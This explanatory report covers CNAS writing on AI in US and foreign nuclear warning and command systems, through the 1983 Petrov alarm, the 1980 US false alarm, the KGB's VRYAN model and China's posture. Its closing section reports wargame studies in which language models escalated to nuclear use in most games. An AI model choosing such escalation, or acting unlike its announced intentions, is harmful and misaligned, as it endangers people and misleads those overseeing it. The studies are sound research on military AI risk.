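# CNAS analysis of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning

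## How nuclear warning and command work, and who at CNAS has studied AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn a government of a missile attack and carry its orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, NC3 links the president to satellites and radars and to missile silos, bombers and submarines. It has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and some analysts count about 250 separate systems in it. Much of the equipment is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

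Artificial intelligence is advancing quickly during this rebuilding, and military planners have to decide how much of the work software should do. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have written about that decision with various co-authors since the late 2010s. They argue largely from cases, including a false alarm, a friendly-fire accident and a system for guaranteed retaliation. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the arguments are the individual writers' own.

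### From a missile launch to a launch order

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, divides early warning into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.)

Surveillance starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's burning engines within minutes of liftoff. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile as it coasts through space after its engines burn out. Correlation means combining the sensor data with intelligence about anything else that might be hostile. In the warning step, automated displays show the event to operators, who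 hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the data are valid.

Assessment is a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, makes that judgment for North America. The commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, validates warnings for other regions. Computers have done a lot of work by this stage, but the assessment the president hears also includes a human opinion of the data.

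The assessment goes over an emergency conference line to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Military leaders describe the apparent attack and explain the options, but they can only advise. According to a separate briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can authorize nuclear use, without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication," not the "chain of command."

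A military aide stays near the president with the "football," a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, with enough time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president then authenticates the order by giving Pentagon officials a personal code, reportedly from a card known as the "biscuit." This step verifies the president's identity but does not test whether the warning behind the order was correct.

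STRATCOM then sends Emergency Action Messages to the crews of silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the command centers on the ground, aircraft can stand in for them. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, is a flying command post for the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B relays orders to the forces, and its crew can also launch land-based missiles directly. A missile from Russia would arrive in only about half an hour, and the system's designers favored speed throughout. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision."

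Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, point out that India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies led by their prime ministers, while China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to replace. American procedure is therefore a poor guide to where software might enter other countries' systems.

### Always, never, and two ways for a warning to be wrong

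The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never detonate for any other reason. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. Cortino and Murphy apply it to the command system too, so a genuine order must get through under any conditions, and nothing else may cause a launch.

The two demands conflict. A spare route for launch orders, such as the E-6B, makes a real order more likely to reach the missiles, but it also adds another place where something could go wrong. Extra locks and checks reduce that risk but make a real order less likely to get through. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite his judgment in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, their paper on automation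 and nuclear weapons.

Early warning has a similar conflict between avoiding false positives, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening, and avoiding false negatives, which are failures to warn of real attacks. A more sensitive sensor misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms.

The United States guards against false alarms with dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor should confirm a suspected attack. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each raises a false alarm on one watch in a thousand, and that their faults are unrelated. Both will raise a false alarm on the same watch only about once in a million watches. But if each also misses one real attack in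 a hundred, a commander who requires confirmation from both will miss about two in a hundred. The commander will also have to wait for the missile to climb into the radar's view. The rule therefore greatly reduces false positives, but adds somewhat more false negatives and some delay.

In practice the rule is less strict than this arithmetic implies. The Department of Defense describes the two sources as an aid to assessment and lets the commander judge whether the information is valid. It does not describe confirmation by a second sensor as a strict requirement. Also, only the sensors are independent. Their data are combined in the correlation step, and an error introduced there could affect both.

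A false negative matters less to a country with a second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, held that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. American submarines might well survive an attack on the United States, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president who doubts a warning can choose to wait. A government that expects to lose its weapons on the ground has more reason to want fast, sensitive warning and to accept the false alarms that come with it.

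Horowitz and colleagues use this difference to make their main prediction, that countries that fear losing their ability to launch a second strike will be more willing to accept risky forms of automation than countries that feel secure, which will see little reason to do so. The prediction rests more on theory than on measured patterns. The case that best fits it is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating after the leadership's death.

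### The texts and their authors

Five texts, published over six and a half years, carry most of the argument:

- December 2019: *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green.
- January 2024: *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, by Michael Depp and Scharre, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks.
- January 2025: Scharre's debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, on whether AI would give leaders more time.
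- February 2025: *Averting AI Armageddon*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker on rivalry among the United States, China and Russia.
- June 2026: *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by Scharre and Depp, in which they answer the magazine's questions about their 2024 article.

Scharre, the constant figure in this work, directed the CNAS technology program in 2019 and was executive vice president and director of studies by 2024, when Depp was a research associate on its AI safety and stability project. Neither of Scharre's 2019 co-authors worked at CNAS at the time. Horowitz was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Velez-Green was a defense analyst in Washington who had written a CNAS study of Russian thinking on preemption two years earlier. Stokes, Kendall-Taylor and Lokker, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Kahl, were CNAS researchers.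 Kahl is a Stanford scholar who became under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's senior policy post, in April 2021, according to a Defense News biography.

Horowitz and Velez-Green both joined the government after their paper appeared. Horowitz took leave from Penn in 2022 to direct the Pentagon's Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy, became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities in 2023, and was back at Penn by September 2024, as The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Perry World House director returns to Penn* (2024). Velez-Green is now chief of staff and senior counselor to the under secretary for policy, and the Department of War names him as the principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy.

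These careers give the authors inside knowledge, but also a stake in some of what they and their colleagues assess. According to *Rules of Engagement* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, Horowitz wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy while at the Pentagon. About 58 countries had joined it by November 2024, but China and Russia had not. In January 2024, Depp and Scharre, a former co-author of Horowitz's, called for Washington to build on the declaration's success. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office in 2022, when the department promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. "In the loop" means that a system cannot complete an action without a person's positive input.

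Horowitz returned to the subject on his own in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where he adds countries' beliefs to the explanation from 2019. He argues that the risks countries take with AI in the nuclear domain depend both on how the technology progresses and on how they think it is progressing.

### What these authors mean by AI

The term covers very different software, and much of it is older than the present excitement.

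In a rule-based system, people write the instructions. A programmer might specify that the computer must raise an alert if a heat source of a certain brightness follows a certain path. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the system and trace how it produced a result. Missile warning works this way. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Such programs work well in predictable settings but badly when something happens that their programmers did not foresee.

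Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. It suits tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as recognizing a vehicle in a satellite image. But an adversary can craft an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing. Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that these tools were too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt them late.

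Language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. In the nuclear warning and command chain, they are most likely to be used for decision support, meaning software that gathers or sorts information, makes predictions or recommends actions for a human who decides. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far they have been integrated. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI had begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the American nuclear weapons establishment. That work is weak evidence of integration, because research at a weapons laboratory or a test of what a model knows about nuclear risks is very different from using AI in the warning chain. A year later, Scharre and Depp reported that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence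 analysis and office work, though some work continued, including on cybersecurity for NC3.

The CNAS texts discuss different kinds of software. In the 2019 paper, "automated" and "autonomous" generally refer to rule-based systems unless otherwise specified. Depp and Scharre's historical examples in 2024 involve older automation, but their policy questions concern algorithms that learn from data, such as one that spots signs of a missile being fueled. They do not mention language models. The CSIS debate and the CNAS report date from early 2025, when STRATCOM was writing of "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning," so "AI" in them is best read as including systems that learn. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp were describing the Pentagon's use of AI for planning and office tasks, which is the sort of work language models do.

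These differences limit how far lessons from old accidents apply to new systems. A rule-based program typically fails because its programmers left out a situation, and investigators can often find the gap afterward. A neural network may fail on an ordinary input, for reasons its designers cannot determine by inspecting it. Lessons about operators carry over more easily, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can affect them whichever kind of software produced the alert.

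## The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. A computer analysing data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites had falsely reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and four more false reports soon followed. Petrov told headquarters, correctly, that the system was malfunctioning. CNAS authors cited the case in 2019, 2024 and 2025, each time to argue for human judgment in nuclear warning.

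### What the satellites reported

The satellite system, Oko ("eye"), had nine satellites that took turns watching the American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that saw the launch itself might stretch that to 30 minutes. The military put Oko into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers would have. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, and he took regular shifts in the bunker to keep up with it.

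Sunlight probably caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb natural background light. At that hour, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were aligned. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, brightly enough to resemble a missile's exhaust. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted more launches.

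Petrov described the alert to the BBC's Russian Service thirty years later, in an interview quoted in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. A large red screen showed the word "launch," and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest." As the number of reported launches rose to five, the message changed to "missile strike." But all five reports came from one satellite, and if the sunlight explanation is correct, they had a common cause. The later reports therefore added little evidence of an attack, even though the message became more alarming.

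Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He believed that any US nuclear attack would begin with a massive strike, and five missiles were far too few. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He also thought the alert was suspiciously clean, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Operators watching for missiles by other means told him they had detected none.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it looks. If radar could give only about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that flies for about 30, the screens would also have been empty for the first half of a real attack. Petrov decided without proof, and learned he was right only when nothing had exploded 23 minutes later. He told the BBC that he had never been sure, and put the odds at 50-50.

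### Context, and the words on the screen

Depp and Scharre stress that Petrov knew things that were not in the satellite data, and cite the small number of missiles and the silent radars. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Scharre cited the number of missiles and the newness of the system, and added that Petrov understood the consequences of a mistake. He said an AI system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was trained to do."

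Scharre's argument is better applied to circumstances that nobody lists in advance than to the two clues he cites. A programmer could have written both into the software, for instance by having the computer mark any alarm of fewer than twenty missiles as doubtful and assign lower confidence to its alarms during its first year of service. But those rules are easy to think of only after 1983, and Oko's designers were not inclined to list reasons for doubting the system. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), they took particular pride in having computers, rather than people, assess the signals.

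Oko's sensors measured a bright spot of infrared light. "Launch" was an interpretation of that measurement, and "missile strike" was an interpretation of several such interpretations. Horowitz and colleagues argue that an alert reading "flash" would have been more transparent and less likely to lead the operator into automation bias. Depp and Scharre apply the same idea to a machine-learning system trained to recognize a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling," an analyst may look for more information, since a crew might fuel a missile for an exercise or as a precaution. If it reports "preparing to launch," its output already includes a conclusion about intent.

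The 2019 paper acknowledges that plainer wording requires the human to take an extra step to interpret the data. That step takes time when there is half an hour or less to decide, and two officers may interpret the same flash differently. The 1983 case does not show that wording matters, because Petrov read "launch" and "missile strike" and still rejected the warning. The evidence that such words sway people comes from experiments on overtrust in automation, mostly in aviation.

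### What an alarm is worth

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the chance of an attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. If an attack comes, the system detects it 99% of the time. If none comes, it still raises an alarm on 1 watch in 1,000. Over ten million watches there will be about 100 attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the siren is therefore dealing with one of roughly 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real:

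P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

In the example, the chance of a real attack given an alarm is about 1%. The 99% is the chance of an alarm given an attack, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that an attack is real, especially when a screen shows "launch" with the "highest" reliability.

If engineers cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 watch in 10,000, an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack. Perfect detection would hardly change the original 1%. The officer's starting belief matters as much as the sensor. In September 1983 relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad, and an officer might have thought an attack far more likely than 1 in 100,000. With a starting belief of 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original sensor would mean about a 50% chance of attack.

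The number of missiles detected changes the odds again. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles is fifty times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack, so the officer should divide the odds of a real attack by fifty.

| Starting chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Same, if it shows only five missiles |
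|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 watch in 1,000 | about 1% | about 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 watch in 10,000 | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 watch in 1,000 | about 50% | about 2% |

On these figures, Petrov's argument about five missiles was very strong, stronger than his own 50-50 estimate suggests he thought. But the factor of fifty depends on a belief about American war plans. A small first strike against command centers is conceivable, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small raids would have reason to launch one.

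Petrov's rule also depends on the usual size of false alarms, which are not always small. Forden and colleagues recount that on 9 November 1979, American missile crews received a false warning of a massive Soviet strike. An officer relying on Petrov's rule would have found that warning more believable because of its size.

### One officer as evidence

Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders," and that somebody else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If so, the case is much stronger evidence for having an engineer who knows the software intimately on duty than for expecting people in general to overrule a machine. The case also reflects a selection effect, since it became famous because Petrov was right.

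How much depended on him is also disputed. According to the BBC, Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, disagreed in a 2022 post on the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, meaning to fire its missiles before any enemy warhead had landed. Its forces were organized to absorb an attack and then retaliate. An alarm went up the chain automatically, whatever the duty officer did, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it: the command centers of the early-warning army and of the Air Defense Forces, and then the General Staff. In Podvig's view, someone would certainly have recognized the alarm as false. If nobody had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces, and would not have launched missiles until nuclear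 weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

Podvig still thinks Petrov made a good decision under stress, but acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The 2000 article also said the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled its officers telephoning him for more information. If Podvig is right about the posture, the main protection in 1983 was a policy of waiting, backed by several layers of people. That supports the preference for human control in the CNAS analysis, but it makes the single operator less important than he is in the CNAS account.

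American officers faced a comparable false alarm three years earlier and handled it less well. Podvig reconstructs it from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The staff also had data directly from the satellites and radars that watch for such missiles, and those sensors had detected nothing. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

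NORAD had judged the information false by 2:40, but at 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon still referred the matter to a more senior conference, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. A faulty 47-cent computer chip had caused it by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD. When the fault recurred on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

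According to a Senate report, officers at all the command posts were convinced during the 3 June alert that the data were wrong. They still followed their procedures, which were based on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the design of the network and the assumptions behind it matter more. The episode also gives reason to doubt that plainer alerts will be enough, because the staff at Strategic Air Command had the sensor data beside the summary display and still acted on the summary.

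The American record is reassuring in one respect, because operators who regularly handle false alarms learn to expect them, much as the Bayes example shows they should. In 1979 and 1980, operators held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about signals that might have been missiles. They judged fewer than 100 of these signals a year to be potentially threatening, and none was an attack.

### Better sensors and stricter thresholds

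After the 1983 alarm, engineers improved the early-warning system. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite in geostationary orbit the following year. The missile fields were then always in view from two very different angles, so sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. Programmers also rewrote the software to filter out reflected sunlight, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. But the improvement depends on keeping the satellites working. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported in March 2025 that Russia's current system seemed to be down to three satellites, and in December 2025 that its space segment was "not in good shape."

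In the CNAS analysis, Horowitz and colleagues expect that more advanced automation could reduce false alarms, and Depp and Scharre list better early warning among the benefits of AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past launches. Still others could look for patterns in the readings that indicate a broken sensor, which might have helped in June 1980.

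A learning system may not have done better than Oko in 1983. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields may have been the first since the system became operational. If so, a program trained on earlier data would have had no example of it. Engineers can train software on such events after they occur, and by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena that look like missiles. Missile tests and space launches provide many examples of real launches. But there are no examples of a nuclear attack, as Scharre pointed out in the debate. So software can learn to tell a missile from a cloud, but it has no data for learning whether a real launch is the start of a war. Agahi also thinks that making this judgment requires political and military context that AI may lack.

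A government can also reduce false alarms without better sensors by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm, but the system will then miss more attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter setting cuts false alarms from 1 watch in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but lowers detection from 99% to 90%. An alarm is then real about 8% of the time instead of 1%, but the system misses 10 attacks in 100 instead of 1. A second viewing angle reduces false alarms while avoiding most of these additional misses, because it supplies new information.

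Where to set the threshold depends on whether a country's weapons would survive a missed attack and on how its government would respond to a warning. A false alarm does little harm if the government will wait for explosions before retaliating, but it can do great harm if the government will launch on the warning alone.

### China's fear of missed attacks

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that American officials worry first about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning system will miss a real attack. They wrote that this was because Chinese officials considered their country's early warning inadequate and the United States was getting better at fast strikes that are hard to detect, so a disarming attack might succeed before Beijing knew of it. China therefore fits their prediction about states that fear for their second-strike capability, and they reported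 that it was investing heavily in AI for decision support, partly to avoid missing an attack.

The paper has less evidence about Chinese attitudes than the word "officials" suggests. It relies on a 2018 article by Lora Saalman in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture*, that research covered 904 Chinese-language technical writings about AI and found that they focused mainly on solving false negatives. This does not establish how China's leaders would weigh a doubtful alarm, because engineers write about the problems they have been asked to solve, and a country with weak sensors will ask them to detect more. Jamestown also cites the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which is closer to official doctrine. It calls for rapid response and for land-based missiles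 on high alert, and says very little about false alarms.

China's warning system has improved a great deal since 2019. In its annual report on the Chinese military, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward what it calls an early warning counterstrike capability. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the Pentagon's definition, which is close to launch on warning: a warning allows China to launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead detonates. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the same document that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also thinks China has ground radars that can confirm what the satellites detect, and has probably loaded more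 than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which such a counterstrike would require.

This is a rival's assessment, and most of it concerns equipment. The ability to launch on warning does not prove that China's leaders have decided to do so. The report also contains less information than earlier editions because its new format concentrates on recent information, as Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

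Better sensors should ease the fear that Horowitz and colleagues described, since China is now less likely to miss an attack. But they also make launch on warning possible, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous than it was for the Soviet Union in Podvig's account. The Jamestown Foundation reported in 2025 that the move toward launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data. It also found that Chinese experts were debating the vulnerabilities of doing so, which suggests that Chinese concern about false alarms has grown since the 2018 study.

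## The Soviet computer model that was meant to foresee an American attack

Warning satellites such as Oko can detect an attack only after missiles have launched. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, wanted much earlier warning. In the mid-1970s it developed a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack," to track the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. The KGB intended to use the program to warn Soviet leaders when that balance had become so unfavorable that they might need to strike first.

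Most public knowledge of the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review was top secret until the US government declassified it in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It never saw the program's data, so its account is second-hand.

### A single number for Soviet power

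VRYAN went into service in 1979. Its database had 40,000 weighted elements, and about 200 KGB employees kept it current. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor pool and currency reserves. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

The program turned all this into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its experts considered the country safe from an American first strike at 60, but would have preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage of the review, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, received monthly reports.

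The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts used it to warn of an attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike if it ever had decisive superiority. Nothing in the database could test that assumption, and there was some reason to doubt it, since in 1984 the Soviet Union was 15 points below the level that the experts considered safe and the United States did not attack. The Soviet decline may well have been real, but even an accurate measurement of it could not have shown what the United States intended.

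### The feedback loop

Horowitz and colleagues argue that VRYAN amplified Soviet fears through a feedback loop that began with the leaders' existing beliefs. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. He made military intelligence about a possible first strike the service's top priority, so officers abroad knew what their superiors in Moscow expected to hear.

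The KGB then sent its foreign stations lists of things to look for, also under the name VRYAN (or RYAN). Stations were to watch for mobilization, activity around the president's airborne command post, and movements of gold on Wall Street and of rare paintings. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing. None of the political officers working on VRYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent, but the station sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow.

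According to Horowitz and colleagues, the program turned slanted information of this kind into a quantitative assessment for the leaders. Their own suspicion now looked like independent evidence. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that they found a model presented as scientific especially credible. As the leaders grew more afraid, they demanded more reporting, and the stations sent more alarming reports.

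Two London officers complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong about American intentions, which supports the account of slanted reporting. It is less certain that such reports moved the score much, because a good part of the database, as the board describes it, was economic and military data that a rumor from London would hardly have changed. The board also could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. It found no link between the program and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the scores. The loop might have worked almost as well without a computer, since frightened leaders would have read the alarmist reports anyway.

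### Able Archer 83 and the dispute over the war scare

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners overestimated the missiles' range and calculated that Moscow would get only about eight minutes' warning of a strike.

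In the 1983 exercise, NATO tested new release procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert, whereas in earlier years its forces had been at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The American officers running the exercise had evidence of the unusual Soviet alert but did nothing. The board thought they had made the right choice, but by instinct, since nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

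Analysts have disagreed ever since about whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack. *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, a CIA article by Ben Fischer, lists the possibilities in a heading: "Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?" US intelligence concluded in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, and dismissed their statements as propaganda. The board concluded in 1990 that at least some leaders had genuinely feared one, but it called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

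These explanations can overlap. The CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* traces the Soviet perception of a threat partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, but also finds that the Kremlin exploited the scare for domestic political purposes. According to interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the General Staff had concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. That is a reason to doubt that a low score would have triggered a Soviet first strike, although Soviet military writings also held that the side that struck first had an overwhelming advantage.

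The board mainly criticized the 1984 estimates for their single, confident conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out each major explanation and weigh separately how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. VRYAN's single score did not allow this kind of comparison.

### Why a model cannot learn the signs of a surprise attack

Better reporting would not have made VRYAN reliable. Horowitz and colleagues argue that any program for predicting a surprise nuclear attack, whether rule-based or trained on data, has the same problem, because there has never been such an attack between nuclear powers. Analysts writing the rules do not know which signs to trust, and a learning system has no examples to learn from.

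Even perfect surveillance, which would detect troops mobilizing, could not detect a decision that the other side's leaders had not yet made. It also may not distinguish a country preparing to strike first from one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch its missiles before they are destroyed. During Able Archer, for example, each side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for an attack.

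Software can still detect unusual activity. Horowitz and colleagues compare the options to malware detection. Some programs look for known signatures of malicious code, while others use anomaly detection, learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. An intelligence service could use anomaly detection to scan far more data than its analysts could read.

As with Petrov's five missiles, how far an anomaly should shift the odds of an attack depends on how much more likely it is before an attack than at other times. Peacetime data can show how often an anomaly appears when no attack is coming, but no data can show how often it would appear before one. To use invented numbers, suppose a pattern of military activity appears in one peacetime week in a thousand. Seeing it would multiply the odds of an attack by 500 if it also appeared before half of all attacks, but would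 leave the odds unchanged if it appeared before only one attack in a thousand. The lower figure could be right, because an enemy who wants surprise will try to avoid unusual activity. A detector trained on earlier Able Archers would have correctly flagged the 1983 exercise as abnormal, but a leader who took the flag as a sign of attack would have been wrong.

In the CSIS debate of January 2025, Scharre accepted AI for some work in the nuclear enterprise, such as designing computer chips, but opposed it in nuclear decision-making. He made a similar distinction within intelligence work, where he accepted software that identifies a mobile missile launcher but not software that predicts an attack. This distinction is easy to defend because engineers can collect thousands of pictures of launchers, and an analyst can check the software's answer against the image. There is no comparable set of examples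 for predicting a nuclear attack, and an analyst can't check the prediction in the same way.

That distinction is harder to maintain once someone adds up the results. If software finds forty launchers outside their bases instead of the usual ten, somebody will ask what the increase means, and it could easily be treated as an indicator of attack. Many of VRYAN's 40,000 elements were probably accurate facts too. Russia already has a place where such facts come together. Horowitz and colleagues point to the National Defense Control Center in Moscow, which opened in 2014 and combines information for conventional and nuclear operations.

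### Language models in simulated crises

The missing-data problem also applies to language models, because the lack of real attacks affects testing as well as training. Their training on extensive writing about strategy and history lets them generate analysis of a crisis that has never happened, but nobody can check their forecasts of nuclear war against a record of outcomes. Researchers have instead put models into invented crises to see which actions they select.

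Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues conducted an early experiment in 2024 in which five models each ran simulations with eight countries over a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Violent and nuclear actions were rare, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but they occurred with most of the models.

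In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much higher rates. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

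Payne reports that 95% of the games crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons on the battlefield. The models differed in how often they reached each level:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

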